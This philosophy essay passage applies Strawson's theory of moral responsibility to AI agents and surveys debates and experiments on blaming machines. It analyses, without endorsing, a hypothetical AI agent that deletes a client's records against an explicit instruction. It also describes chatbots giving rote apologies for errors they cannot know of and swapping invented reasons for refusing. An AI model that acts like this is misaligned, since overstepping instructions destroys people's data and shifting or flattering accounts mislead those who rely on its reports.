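But this makes smaller changes harder to handle. Suppose a society exempts people with delusions but knowingly blames people for what they fail to do when severely depressed. Its concept of responsibility is nearly the same as ours, so saying that depressed people there are responsible only in a different sense isn't much of an answer. A better question is whether this society has reasons of its own to exempt them. If a depressed woman doesn't answer her friends' letters because she can't get out of bed, her silence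 shows no lack of regard for them, and a society that cares about quality of will should recognise that.

This criticism relies on Beglin's idea that basic concerns provide a standard for the practice. De Mesel and Heyndels think their account and his support each other, but they also say that such concerns explain our practices without justifying them. De Mesel makes a similar point in *Are our moral responsibility practices justified?* (2018), where he rejects D. Justin Coates's view that Strawson's lecture justifies these practices. Beglin's account is compatible with De Mesel and Heyndels's as long as a concern can be a standard for part of the practice without justifying the whole.

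Fischer and Ravizza's example of a society that doesn't hold women responsible is easier to answer if its members believe that women are like children, because they are then wrong by their own criteria. They may not discover their mistake if they never listen to women. Biopolitical Philosophy reports a similar worry from disability critics about disabled people. If the society knows that women have the same capacities as men and exempts them anyway, the example raises the same problem as the islanders.

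### Do all human beings share the same concerns?

Beglin admits that this is an empirical question he can't settle. He is hopeful because all human communities seem to distinguish a stumble from a shove, and help given out of real concern from help given for the helper's own ends. Communities can still differ in how harshly they blame and what they regard as ill will. Some individuals may lack the concern for quality of will, but Beglin thinks this doesn't matter, because the practice reflects the group. He also allows that quality of will may not be the only basic concern.

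Tamler Sommers, whom Shoemaker discusses, doubts that any conditions for responsibility are universally true. The ancient Greeks treated Oedipus as blameworthy, although he didn't know the man he had killed was his father. In some honour cultures, people may take revenge for a killing on the killer's brother or another member of his tribe.

Shoemaker replies that all human beings may be prone to the same kinds of emotion, even if different things provoke them in different societies. Some cultures may rely more on shame or disdain than on anger. He adds that the ways people express anger can seem foreign to outsiders, but whether those ways are right is an ethical question, separate from whether the anger is fitting. He notes that Aristotle's description of anger as a response to slights is still easy to recognise.

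The example of the brother counts against Beglin only if people blame the brother as they blame the killer. They may know that he did nothing wrong and attack him to hurt the killer or restore their own family's honour. Oedipus is a harder case, but people may have felt horror at what he had done without thinking that he had shown his father contempt. The examples don't show that any society is indifferent to quality of will, but they suggest that other concerns, such as honour, can matter more in practice. Beglin, following Watson, thinks such culturally acquired concerns are answerable to the basic ones and not the other way round, but the common patterns he mentions don't establish this.

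Even if all societies share the same concerns, they might require different capacities of a responsible agent. A society with very simple rules might demand so little that small children would count as responsible. Beglin replies that people everywhere are vulnerable to injury, depend on each other and want some say in how others treat them, so any human society needs broadly similar rules. He thinks it would be bizarre for a community to require only an infant's capacities when its adults are capable of so much more.

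Beglin accepts that these concerns are still contingent facts about human beings. Rational beings of another kind might not share them, and a similar question arises about machines. Philosophers who think moral standards apply to every rational being will find this unacceptable. Beglin regards this as one side of a wider dispute about the nature of morality and doesn't claim to have settled it.

### Does "merits" bring back the usual order?

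Heyndels and De Mesel think Shoemaker faces a dilemma much like Todd's. Suppose all human beings had a sense of anger like the islanders'. On the crude view, which Shoemaker rejects, people merit anger whenever human beings are built to respond to them with anger, so deluded Tom would merit it. If he would not merit it however people responded, their responses seem to make no difference to whether he merits anger. It is then natural to say that anger fits only envious Tom because only he is to blame, which is the usual order of explanation.

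Shoemaker's paper contains part of an answer. He imagines missing a lunch date with a friend because he would rather stay home and watch a repeat on television. Her anger is fitting because he showed too little regard for her, and this is a fact about him that doesn't depend on her anger. But he thinks a lack of regard makes anger fitting because human beings are built to respond to it with anger.

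Shoemaker adds that nobody could say how much regard is reasonable without relying on a sense of what merits anger. In his example, George gives his wife Martha the same ugly carnations every anniversary. She hates them and longs for a surprise, but she can't ask for one without spoiling it. Nearly anyone else who gave her flowers with such good intentions would have shown enough good will, but he thinks her anger at George is fitting.

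Shoemaker thinks that when people disagree about what merits anger, one of them may have better judgement. He compares such a person to a sommelier, who knows more about wine than most diners but still recommends bottles for how they taste. However, he describes the better judge as someone more attuned to the value. If the value was already there to notice, it doesn't seem to depend on anger. If "better" only means "more like our own judgement", the islanders can claim that theirs is better. Shoemaker accepts that some disagreements may remain even between people with equally refined judgement.

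Heyndels and De Mesel suggest that Shoemaker could adopt Michael McKenna's view that being blameworthy and meriting anger depend on each other. In their longer paper, they also offer him the criterion thesis. On this proposal, human responses determine the criteria for blame, and those criteria determine whether anger at a particular person is fitting.

The criterion thesis seems the better repair, because it preserves Shoemaker's distinction between the standard and the particular case. Deluded Tom doesn't merit anger by our criteria, whatever the islanders feel. But the usual order then holds again for particular people, as it does on De Mesel's reading of Strawson.

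## Whether a machine is exempt

Priya, an accountant, uses an AI agent, a program built on a large language model that can carry out computer tasks by itself. She asks it to free space on the office drive and tells it not to delete any client's records. It deletes seven years of accounts belonging to Leon, a baker. When she asks why, it replies that the drive was nearly full and the folder looked like an old copy. It adds that it should have asked her first and that it is sorry for the trouble it caused them both. For the rest of the year, it asks before it deletes anything.

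If a new clerk had done this, Priya would resent his carelessness and perhaps forgive him after the apology. She would take it for granted that he was a responsible agent. The machine doesn't obviously have a plea that the clerk lacks. Nobody forced it to delete the folder, and it isn't a child or the victim of a hypnotist. But few people would conclude that it is therefore a responsible agent, and we should be able to use Strawson's account to decide whether they are right to hesitate.

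### The argument that machines need pass no test

The most direct argument for admitting machines comes from a student paper, Laura Cromzigt's *Strawson's take on responsibility applied to AI* (2016). She starts from Braham and van Hees's conditions of responsibility and reads their condition of agency strictly, as requiring an agent to know what it is doing, have reasons for doing it and be the uncaused source of its own considerations. Nobody can tell whether a machine meets this condition. Because determinism may be true, nobody can tell whether a human being does either, yet people hold each other responsible. She asks why machines should have to meet independent conditions if human beings don't.

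This is partly right. If Tom cannot plead determinism, Priya cannot exclude the machine from the moral community just because earlier causes settled what it would do. It also does not matter in itself that those causes included engineers who wrote and trained a program, since that is only one way earlier causes can settle something.

Cromzigt's condition of agency combines requirements that Strawson separates. Strawson doesn't require an uncaused source, but he still cares whether people knew what they were doing, because ignorance bears on the quality of their will. A machine that has no idea what it is doing can't show disregard for anyone, whether or not determinism is true.

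Cromzigt herself ends with new conditions, which she calls psychological. She suggests that people will give something a "trial membership" of the moral community if they see it as a complex agent that has intentions, takes in reasons and adjusts its behaviour when they blame it. Priya's agent might well get a trial on these terms. But Cromzigt observes that people blame their cars, their computers and the weather, so seeing something as an agent doesn't settle whether it is one.

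### The missing presumption

Priya presumes that the clerk is answerable because nearly every adult who could do his job can also understand her complaint. Someone who can work out the tax on a wedding cake can almost certainly see why losing her accounts would upset a baker. Priya knows this from her experience with people, and she has no comparable experience with machines. An AI agent may work out the tax faster than the clerk and then miss something a ten-year-old would notice, or handle a request well one day and badly the next because she worded it differently. She can therefore infer less from its fluency than from the clerk's.

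Strawson's list of exemptions doesn't settle whether an AI agent belongs to the moral community. In the talk *Responsibility and the Exclusion of Neurodivergent People, Other-than-human Animals, and Youths* (2024), one of his critics points out that he determines who belongs by identifying who doesn't. This works well enough if one starts with human beings and excludes some of them. But an AI agent's absence from the list doesn't show that it belongs, since a slate that falls off a roof isn't on the list either.

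In *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences* (2021), Nicholas Smith and Darby Vickers classify machines without an inner life as exempt, like small children. In a note, they consider the objection that this is a category mistake, because nobody would think of exempting an alarm clock. They accept either description, since the machine isn't responsible on either.

However, the choice between these descriptions affects who has to produce the evidence. If the agent counts as a member unless something exempts it, Priya needs a sign of some incapacity before she stops resenting it. If it counts as more like the alarm clock until someone shows otherwise, those who think it answerable must show that it has the capacities a member needs. At present the second starting point seems more reasonable, because nobody has seen machines grow up and live among people as everyone has seen children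 do. But a machine could still be answerable, as the electrician in the recovery ward was, even if nobody could reasonably presume that it was.

### Testing the agent against the exemptions

Abnormality doesn't settle whether Priya's agent is exempt. The agent is unlike any person, but thousands of copies of it may be running in other offices, and among them it is normal. As with Mr Spock, exemption depends on whether its differences from people amount to an incapacity. Abnormality could still support a temporary plea. If the supplier had installed a faulty update the night before, Priya might accept that the agent wasn't working as usual, much as Tom's friends say that he wasn't himself.

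The exemption for immaturity fits the agent only loosely. A child grows into full membership of the moral community partly by living through quarrels like Maya's over her brother's bicycle. The next version of the agent may behave better too, but mainly because engineers have retrained it.

As for relationships, the agent can take requests, report problems and object to a plan, which is much of what Priya wants from a colleague. It may be incapable of friendship, but Strawson allows for partial incapacity, so it might be answerable to her at work and nowhere else. Memory is a practical obstacle, because many AI agents begin each session with no record of the last one unless someone has stored it. If the agent has no record of Monday when Priya complains on Tuesday, she is like someone complaining to a man with severe amnesia, who may fully understand the complaint but be unable to recognise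 the deed as his own.

If moral sense requires guilt and the agent feels nothing, the agent lacks moral sense and is exempt. If moral sense requires only that one can feel bound by what others may expect, it is less clear whether the agent is exempt. The agent's reply suggests that it recognises an obligation to ask first, but it might produce the same reply without treating anything as an obligation.

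| Ground of exemption | Does it cover Priya's agent? | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormality | No verdict: the agent is odd for a person and ordinary for its kind | Only evidence that the oddity is an incapacity, such as a faulty update |
| Immaturity | Perhaps, if it is still acquiring what it lacks | Whether it applies her complaint to cases that nobody mentioned |
| Incapacity for relationships | In some respects | Whether it keeps track of her interests and its own promises for months |
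| No moral sense, meaning no guilt | Yes, if it feels nothing | Signs of feeling that imitation of people doesn't explain |
| No moral sense, meaning no sense of being bound | Unclear | Whether it leaves records alone when deleting them would help its task and nobody would notice |

### Whether a member must have feelings

The two readings of moral sense correspond to a dispute about whether a machine could be responsible without feeling anything. For Smith and Vickers, a full member of the moral community must be capable of reactive attitudes, see them as demands for a certain regard, and be able to respond to them. They adopt Hieronymi's view that the capacities ordinary in the actual community set the standard. On this view, a machine is responsible if the community is disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes and the machine really has these capacities in the way members generally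 do.

Smith and Vickers think emotions are part of the reactive attitudes, so on their view only a machine with an inner life can be morally responsible. They call such a machine strong AI, and in 2021 they thought it was quite far off. Weak AI, in their sense, might behave just like a person, but it would have no will and so could not show good will or ill will.

They consider the objection that machines without feelings may soon take part in most moral decisions, which would change what counts as ordinary. They reply that if 55% of the world's population were three or younger, people still wouldn't blame a three-year-old for murder. They are surely right, but their example, like Emilsson's example of widespread delusions, counts against a standard based on what is ordinary. The three-year-old is exempt because he can't understand what he has done. If understanding is the standard, one can't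 exempt Priya's agent just because it lacks other things that human adults ordinarily have, such as a temper.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that moral agency requires sentience, which at a minimum is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines creatures that behave exactly as moral agents do but have no experiences. A human being asks one of them to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. Véliz doubts that a creature that has never felt pain is responding to that reason when it moves. She concludes that algorithms can't act from good or ill will because they lack sentience. This is a serious challenge for a follower of Strawson, whose best-known example is a trodden hand, because it is hard to see how a being with no idea of what pain is could show contempt for somebody's pain.

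But Leon's loss isn't much like having a hand trodden on. He will spend weeks looking for old receipts, and Priya is annoyed mainly because the agent ignored her instruction. It seems someone could understand what is wrong with that without having suffered anything similar. Véliz can reply that lost time and ignored instructions matter to people only because they can be frustrated, worried or let down, and that a machine that has never felt anything knows that they mind but not what minding is. But then the agent's ignorance is like that of a very detached person. Spock understands that Ruth has a claim on him, and it isn't obvious that he must share her feelings to be answerable for ignoring it.

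Véliz also argues from how machines behave, but this argument is less convincing today. She wrote that no reasons could convince an algorithm to change the goal for which its makers had programmed it, and her examples include chess programs and self-driving cars. People can now argue with a language model and often change what it does next. Véliz would probably reply that the argument affects the model as a further instruction, not as a reason. But she would then be relying on the model's lack of sentience, and its behaviour would no longer separately support her view.

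Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks that all this is more than the practice requires. Nobody can see other people's reasons, so praise and blame respond to what people do. They also condition people, because disapproval is painful and approval is pleasant. A man who helps his neighbour only to impress bystanders gets the same thanks as one who helps out of kindness. Gogoshin therefore requires only the capacity to act reliably in accordance with moral norms. A robot that has this capacity is a responsible agent, and since responsible agents are members of the moral community, it is a member too. Although Gogoshin finds the standard by looking at the practice, the robot's capacity makes it responsible and its responsibility makes it a member, so membership does not help explain why the robot is responsible.

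This argument doesn't justify its inference from what people can observe to what they care about. Just as a doctor sees a rash and treats the infection causing it, people see a friendly act and feel grateful for the kindness they think motivated it. They feel less grateful if they learn that the helper was performing for an audience. Strawson's excuses would also make little sense if only behaviour mattered, since they concern what the agent knew and meant.

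Gogoshin's standard also has an odd result for wrongdoers. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsibility, even though others treat them as responsible. Robert Harris might then escape blame because he was so bad, and Priya's agent would become less answerable each time it wrongly deleted a folder.

Philosophers haven't come closer to agreement as language models have improved. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes accommodating views, on which a machine with a sufficiently complex organisation could be a moral agent, from sceptical ones, on which present systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. It also reports a recent argument, drawn from Hannah Arendt and from Strawson's reactive attitudes, that language models can't be authors because they can't be accountable for what they produce.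 Both camps, and even the argument that invokes Strawson, follow the usual order in assuming that one must first find out whether the system has the properties that make something an agent.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) holds that a responsible agent must be able to take on commitments, which requires thoughts that are about things in their own right, not merely because observers interpret them that way. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who use it, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. They compute a probability for each possible next piece of text and then select one, often partly at random. In his view this isn't choosing, even in models that generate and compare several lines of reasoning before they answer.

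Keshet is right that chance doesn't add responsibility. The deletion isn't more the agent's own because it would have spared Leon's folder on another run. But describing the mechanism doesn't by itself show that nothing is choosing. One could describe Tom's envy as nerve cells firing, and that would be no defence. For Strawson, it matters whether Priya's complaint means anything to the agent. Keshet's comparison with the thermometer is relevant to that, though a thermometer can't answer the complaint or apply it to another folder.

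### Whether design is a kind of manipulation

Even if a machine understands complaints, perhaps it is exempt because someone designed its goals. Courtenage (2023) argues for this in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* without relying on consciousness. He thinks feeling can't be necessary for responsibility, because people hold companies responsible although no company feels anything. At first sight, an intelligent machine can meet the same conditions as a well-organised company. It can choose between options, aim at an outcome and have information about which outcomes are harmful.

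Courtenage thinks the machine nevertheless fails the condition of control. He compares it to the victim of what Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control. The victim does what he wants, but a manipulator has secretly arranged for him to want it. A man whose options are limited to various ways of hurting his neighbour may still be responsible for freely picking one, but he isn't responsible if someone plants the desire to hurt the neighbour and removes every other intention. According to Courtenage, a machine's designers control it in this second way, because they have to make sure it pursues their goal. Companies are not controlled this way, because their human members bring their own desires.

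He calls this an excuse, but in Strawson's terms it would be a permanent exemption, because it covers everything a machine ever does and so concerns the agent rather than the injury.

The comparison is a strained account of Priya's case. The hypnotist uses Tom to get rid of Ruth's files, whereas nobody used the agent to get rid of Leon's. Its makers presumably wanted it to follow instructions. Courtenage would reply that the values it acted on still came from its makers. But human beings don't make themselves either. Suppose Leon's parents wanted an heir for the bakery, praised him for every loaf and never let him near another trade. He now loves baking and can't imagine doing anything else. If he sells stale bread as fresh, his upbringing doesn't excuse him.

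Courtenage acknowledges the difficulty and cites Michael Garnett's idea that people remain free enough to be responsible for themselves if the influence of educators and others stays below a threshold. He suggests that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine equally free. His example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. He doesn't say where the threshold lies. The exception may matter more for language models than for the systems he mainly had in mind, such as software that classifies faces, because the makers of a language model don't write out what it should do in each situation. But they do train it to behave in some ways and not others, perhaps very thoroughly.

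Whether influence exempts someone seems to depend on whether it leaves them able to understand the demand for regard and act on it, not on how much influence there was. Parents who patiently teach a girl to listen when others object to what she does influence her enormously, and they make her more answerable. JoJo's father may have influenced his son no more than they did, but he may have destroyed the boy's ability to see why cruelty is wrong. Training that made an AI agent better at understanding the demand for regard and acting on it wouldn't exempt the agent merely because the training was intense.

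Courtenage also considers machines that revise their own programs. He objects that such a machine can judge its design only by standards the design gave it, so the manipulation never ends. But Leon, too, has to judge his upbringing by standards he acquired during it. If this regress exempts every machine, it is hard to see why it wouldn't exempt him.

### What an apology is evidence of

The agent's apology is the part of Priya's story most likely to make people think the agent belongs among those they can blame and forgive. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots' output only looks like an apology. They begin with twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith finds in the weightiest apologies, including accepting responsibility, sharing the moral principle at stake, committing oneself to reform, and feeling sorrow or guilt. A bank's recorded apology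 to callers on hold has hardly any of these features, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's output has few more.

One of their examples shows why a chatbot's apology means so little. A user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that one of its answers a few days earlier had been wrong and had cost $130. The chatbot replied that it was really sorry, understood the frustration and wanted to help make things right, and it asked what the subject had been. It had no information about the mistake except the user's word that there had been one.

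An apology is evidence of guilt only if it would be less likely without guilt. When Priya's clerk apologises, he has to admit a fault he might have hidden, and he may go red or bring the matter up again a week later. The agent's developers trained it on human writing, in which people who cause trouble usually say they are sorry, and developers also train such systems to give replies that users like. The agent would very probably apologise whether or not it felt anything, so its apology doesn't help us decide whether it feels guilt.

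Children's first apologies are also rehearsals, but parents can watch the words become connected with the rest of the child's behavior. The agent's apologies are very well worded from the start, and there is no such change to watch.

Magnus and colleagues also argue that an apology requires beliefs about oneself as oneself. Someone who hears another person say "I am angry" concludes that the other person is angry rather than repeating the words, but a chatbot uses "I" because its training material is full of the word. This argument seems less decisive for an agent that acts. If Priya's agent keeps a log of its own operations, it can distinguish folders it deleted from folders she deleted, and it can correct her if she gets this wrong. It is hard to say whether that amounts to the self-awareness an apology needs, but the agent is doing more than repeating a word from its training material.

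*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compares how users respond to rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots, describes these outputs as "quasi-apologies", or as what users can easily imagine to be apologies. Magnus and colleagues reject the suggestion that such outputs are useful as something less than apologies. They accept for the sake of argument that people can usefully pretend that a chatbot makes assertions, just as people find their way round the night sky by pretending that some stars form Orion's belt. That pretence directs people to facts about the world. Pretending that a chatbot is sorry, they object, directs people only to an imaginary fact about the chatbot.

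That isn't quite true of Priya's agent, because "I should have asked you first" also suggests that it will ask next time. She can check whether it does, and that would be better evidence than the apology. But a spam filter also changes what it does after a correction, and nobody thinks it has taken the complaint seriously. Priya would learn more if the agent applied her complaint to a different kind of case. Suppose she complained only about accounts, but the agent later finds voice messages from Leon's late father in a folder marked "temporary" and asks before clearing them. That would suggest that it at least partly understands why the deletion was wrong.

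A similar test applies to the reasons the agent gives. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, borrows the standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who gives a reason takes on a commitment. If it conflicts with something else they have said, they must give it up or repair it, and they remain bound by the repair. If Priya points out that the drive was half empty, the agent should withdraw its explanation and not offer the same one next month. Magnus and colleagues describe a chatbot running on the model Llama that refused to provide links to its sources, citing copyright. When the user objected, it withdrew this reason and said that its training data contained no web addresses. Brandom's standard requires the withdrawal, but the chatbot gave the new explanation as easily as the old one, so the user has little reason to rely on either. People also invent reasons after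 the fact, as Gogoshin points out, and those who do often lose the trust of others.

Smith and Vickers respond to the problem of imitation by pointing out that we can't observe other people's minds directly either. They recommend judging machines as cautiously as researchers judge octopuses, rather than by the signs we accept from other people. These researchers attribute a human-like capacity to an octopus only when nothing else explains its behaviour. This standard will be harder for a language model to meet than for an octopus, because almost anything the model writes about guilt resembles something in its training material, and an octopus has no human text to imitate.

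It is harder to tell real feelings from imitated ones than to tell real understanding from imitated understanding. If the agent dealt sensibly with every new complaint, including ones unlike any in its training, it would become hard to say how imitating someone who understands differed from understanding. Imitated guilt is easier to conceive of, because a person can show every outward sign of guilt and feel none. Priya could therefore, in principle, collect evidence that the agent is answerable on Watson's account of moral address, but if a moral sense requires guilt, she may never know whether the agent has one.

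### Strawson's human examples

Strawson writes throughout about human beings. The demand he describes extends to "all men", and he asks what is conceivable "for us as we are", so perhaps his account doesn't apply to machines. Biopolitical Philosophy attributes to him the view that neurotypical human adults are "exclusively or canonically" responsible. The difference between these two words matters for Priya's agent, which is excluded whatever it can do if human adults are the only responsible agents. If they are the standard examples, one can ask how much the agent has in common with them.

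The lecture fits the second reading better. Strawson's claims about human nature concern the people who make the demand, who can't stop caring how others regard them. It doesn't follow that only human beings can show them regard or contempt, and none of his exemptions is based on species. People already blame some things that aren't individual human beings. Deborah Tollefsen, whose argument Smith and Vickers discuss, thinks resentment of a tobacco company can be appropriate if the company's behaviour shows ill will and the company can respond to a moral complaint. Companies consist of people, though, so blaming them is a smaller extension of the practice than blaming machines.

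The examples do limit the theory in another way. Human adults who can understand a complaint can nearly always act on it, remember it the next day and feel bad about what they did. Since these abilities come together in the people Strawson describes, we have rarely had to settle which of them a responsible agent needs. Similarly, until doctors could transfer embryos, nobody had to decide whether a child's mother was the woman who gave birth or the woman who provided the egg. If De Mesel and Heyndels are right that practices fix the criteria of responsibility, these criteria may not determine whether an agent that understands Priya's complaint, acts on it and feels nothing is responsible.

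Psychopaths and Mr Spock raise the same question, and Strawson's followers disagree about them too. Watson's treatment of Harris suggests that understanding the demand matters most, while Shoemaker requires empathy, which would exclude the agent as long as it can't care about Leon. Even if Priya knew everything about how her agent works, she would still have to decide between Watson's view and Shoemaker's.

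## Whether treating machines as members would make them responsible

Priya may never have to choose between Watson's view and Shoemaker's, because other people's habits may settle the matter first. Suppose that by 2056 nearly everyone resents AI agents that ignore instructions and forgives those that make up for it, and nobody finds this odd. Leon stays angry with the agent that deleted his accounts until it has restored most of them. Parents scold their children for being rude to the household agent, and they expect it to apologize when it throws away the children's drawings. Whether these habits would make the agents responsible depends on which version of Strawson's reversal one accepts.

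### One habit, several readings

On the obtainment thesis, the agents would be responsible because people held them responsible, regardless of how they worked or whether they understood anything. An agent that ran unchanged from 2026 to 2056 would become responsible when people began holding it responsible. If people in the next country still regarded it as a tool, it would stop being responsible when its owner took it across the border. A community could even make a vending machine responsible by resenting it for long enough. The thesis is no more plausible for machines than for people with severe delusions.

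On the criterion thesis, the answer depends on why people's habits changed. If people began to resent agents because they came to believe that agents understood complaints and cared about them, their concept of responsibility would be the same as ours. If that belief was true, the agents were responsible before anyone resented them. If it was false, everyone in 2056 is mistaken, like the villagers who believed in witches.

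Suppose people know that the agents understand nothing but systematically hold them responsible anyway. The word "responsible" has then changed its meaning, as it has for the islanders who blame Tom, and the agents are responsible only in the new sense.

A third possibility for machines is that our present criteria leave open whether an agent that understands complaints but feels nothing is responsible. If so, people would settle the question by coming to resent such agents, much as they came to treat an emailed promise as a promise "in writing". Treating unfeeling agents as members could then help to make them responsible by settling which abilities count. But an agent without those abilities would not become responsible however people treated it, just as a blank email would not become a promise.

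De Mesel and Heyndels leave some room for this, because they do not insist on one way of stating the criterion. A responsible agent might have to possess certain mental capacities, be a fitting target of reactive attitudes, or be able to act from a will that has some moral quality. For human adults, the choice among these rarely matters. But an unfeeling machine might have the mental capacities, and people could still disagree about whether it had the right kind of will.

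Beglin would look at the concern behind the new habit. If people resent Leon's agent because they care about its regard for him, their resentment makes sense only if the agent can show regard or fail to. If it can't, the community is wrong by its own standard. If people in 2056 instead care only about getting reliable work from their agents, and have found that harsh words improve it, their habit would resemble the teacher's penalties for absence, which the teacher imposes regardless of why the students were away.

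We could find out which concern Leon has by telling him that his agent would have produced the same apology whatever it had deleted. If he feels cheated, he cared about its regard for him. If he doesn't mind and keeps scolding it because scolding works, he is training it, and it is doubtful that he ever resented it. Beglin's reading also limits how a community could settle the open question about unfeeling agents. For example, the community couldn't sensibly decide that only agents with deep voices are answerable, because nobody's regard for others depends on the pitch of their voice.

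On Shoemaker's view, the agents are to blame only if they merit anger. Recorded laughter can make an audience laugh at a feeble joke, and a designer could no doubt build a machine that makes people angry, but neither would show that the response was merited. Leon's anger is merited if the agent showed him too little regard, like the friend who skipped lunch to watch a repeat. But if people's sense of anger changed over thirty years of living with machines, Shoemaker would again have to say whether their judgement or ours was better.

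### Engineering responsibility

The change might be deliberate. Philosophers say there is a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm and nobody seems blameworthy, and many have proposed ways to close such gaps. In *Engineering responsibility*, Nicholas Sars (2022) asks what would follow if they succeeded. He assumes that our practices at least partly determine who counts as a responsible agent. He argues that if engineers could build machines that were fitting participants in those practices, they might be engineering responsibility itself. He thinks people should prepare for this if such machines are likely.

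The answer depends largely on what makes a machine a "fitting" participant. If it must meet the criteria we already have, engineers who built such a machine would have made a new responsible agent without changing what responsibility is, just as building aeroplanes did not change what flight is. But if a machine is fitting whenever people find it natural to blame it and accept its replies, engineers need only produce the right impression. Sars remarks in a note that most viewers of *Star Wars* easily recognise when the bleeps of the robot R2-D2 are indignant. The film-makers chose the bleeps for that purpose, and viewers can recognise the indignation without believing that anything inside the prop is offended.

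Engineers could also change responsibility by changing what people expect of each other. Suppose Leon gets used to an agent that admits every fault at once and never argues. He may lose patience with his apprentice, who sulks for an hour before apologizing, even though the sulking shows that the boy cares. If everyone's expectations shifted this way, people would hold each other responsible on different terms, whether or not any machine was responsible. Sars calls the social surroundings of our responsibility practices the "moral ecology", a term he connects with the work of Manuel Vargas. Machines that take part in quarrels and reconciliations would become part of those surroundings.

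Sars directs his advice to engineers in particular, and reports that a referee asked why the task shouldn't fall to every member of the moral community. The referee seems right to ask, because a firm that sells agents benefits if customers get angry with the agent instead of the firm, so its engineers aren't neutral judges of what a fitting participant is. Sars also suggests that people should adjust both their attitudes towards new machines and their theories of responsibility until the two agree. On that method, a widespread habit of blaming machines is evidence, but people may still decide that the habit was a mistake.

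A more modest notion of artificial responsibility would cover only some of the ways in which people hold each other responsible. Shoemaker distinguishes three. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects on his character, he is answerable for it if others can ask him for his reasons, and he is accountable for it if they can properly resent him. Priya can already call her agent careless, based on how it usually behaves, and ask it why it deleted the folder. This is useful to her even if she doubts that it has a character or real reasons. Resentment is harder to justify, because she would be demanding that the agent take her complaint to heart, which is pointless if it is incapable of doing so. Sars concentrates on accountability because it involves the reactive attitudes, such as resentment.

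Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, report Tollon's argument that people can take the objective attitude towards AI systems and still ascribe responsibility in all three senses. On this view, refusing to resent machines need not leave harms that no one answers for. For example, Leon can regard the agent as a faulty machine and resent Priya for giving it access to the only copy of his accounts.

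But Leon may struggle to know what to feel. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) points out that people make sense of an injury partly by keeping or dropping their resentment as they learn more about the other person's motives, status and character. AI agents can disrupt this process. Leon may lie awake resenting the agent, remember that it is a program, feel foolish, and then reread its apology and resent it again. The article counts this confusion as a second harm, in addition to the loss of his accounts, and holds that it can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real. A settled habit of resenting machines might spare him the confusion, but his peace of mind would rest on a mistake if the agent had no regard to show.

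### How people judged machines in experiments

People were willing to judge machines in some of the same ways as human beings even before they had language models to carry out tasks for them. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports an experiment on this with 614 recruits from the United States, of whom 513 remained after the exclusion of those who failed an attention check or answered too fast.

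Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about a farming company. Jarvis, who manages its potato fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that "can take his own decisions", and he either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season makes many local people ill or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Participants rated how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame he deserved on a scale from one to seven, and said whether he knew about, wanted and intended the pollution.

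Stuart and Kneer expected people to judge the human most harshly and the robot least. They found no significant overall difference in wrongness judgments between the three types of agent. These judgments depended far more on whether Jarvis knew than on the outcome or the type of agent. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.189 for knowledge, 0.018 for the outcome and 0.001 for the type of agent. Knowledge also affected judgments of the robot about as much as judgments of the human.

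So the participants treated "Jarvis didn't know" as relevant in much the same way whether Jarvis was a man or a robot. We would expect an excuse to work this way, and the result is some evidence that people could extend this part of the practice to machines without much effort. However, participants simply read that the robot knew, and people who accept this in a story might not believe it of an actual robot. People can also judge an act wrong without blaming anyone for it, as Stuart and Kneer note, for instance when every choice open to someone is wrong.

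Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about blame and several other kinds of responsibility in a more realistic setting. They ran two experiments, each with 200 participants, based on 100 real defendants in Broward County, Florida. A risk-assessment program called COMPAS had scored the defendants from one to ten. The researchers turned scores up to five into recommendations to grant bail and higher scores into recommendations to deny it. Participants compared AI advisers with human advisers in one experiment, and AI decision-makers with human ones in the other. In both, participants rated statements such as "The (agent) should be blamed for the violation of the rights of the defendant".

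Participants blamed the AI systems about as much as the humans, and held both about equally responsible for causing the result and about equally liable to compensate those harmed. But they gave the humans substantially more of the responsibilities that come before a decision, such as the task of protecting the defendant's rights or an obligation to make sure that somebody does. They expected both to justify their decisions.

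This combination is strange from Strawson's point of view. To resent someone is to think he has flouted a demand, so people should hold a machine to the demand at least as firmly as they blame it for falling short. Many participants may have used "blame" as people do when they blame the weather for a bad harvest. That would fit with the fact that their answers about blame went together with their answers about causes. They also seem to have answered loosely about compensation, since a bail program has no money. Perhaps they had the company behind it in mind.

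Other studies have also had mixed results. Stedtler and Leventi review several of them in a philosophical paper. In one, by Furlough and colleagues, participants blamed a robot about as much as environmental factors when it was described as dependent on people, and almost as much as its human partner when it was described as autonomous. In another, participants gave more responsibility to partners who seemed to have *less* agency, whether these were people, computers or robots.

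Stedtler and Leventi are more worried about who the machines resemble. In one study, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. In another, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices, and interrupted assistants more often than women did. Stedtler and Leventi fear that people will carry such habits back into their dealings with women, since there is evidence that how people treat robots affects how they later treat human beings. They also criticise Strawson's followers for writing as if everyone could demand an apology and expect to get one. If people did admit machines to the moral community, they would probably do so on the unequal terms that already exist.

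How much any such result can prove depends on the reading of the reversal.

| Reading | What experiments on blame could establish |
|---|---|
| Obtainment thesis | That machines are responsible, if the blame is sincere and widespread |
| Criterion thesis | Which facts people count for and against responsibility, though not whether machines satisfy them |
| Beglin | Whether people care about a machine's regard for others, though not whether it has any |
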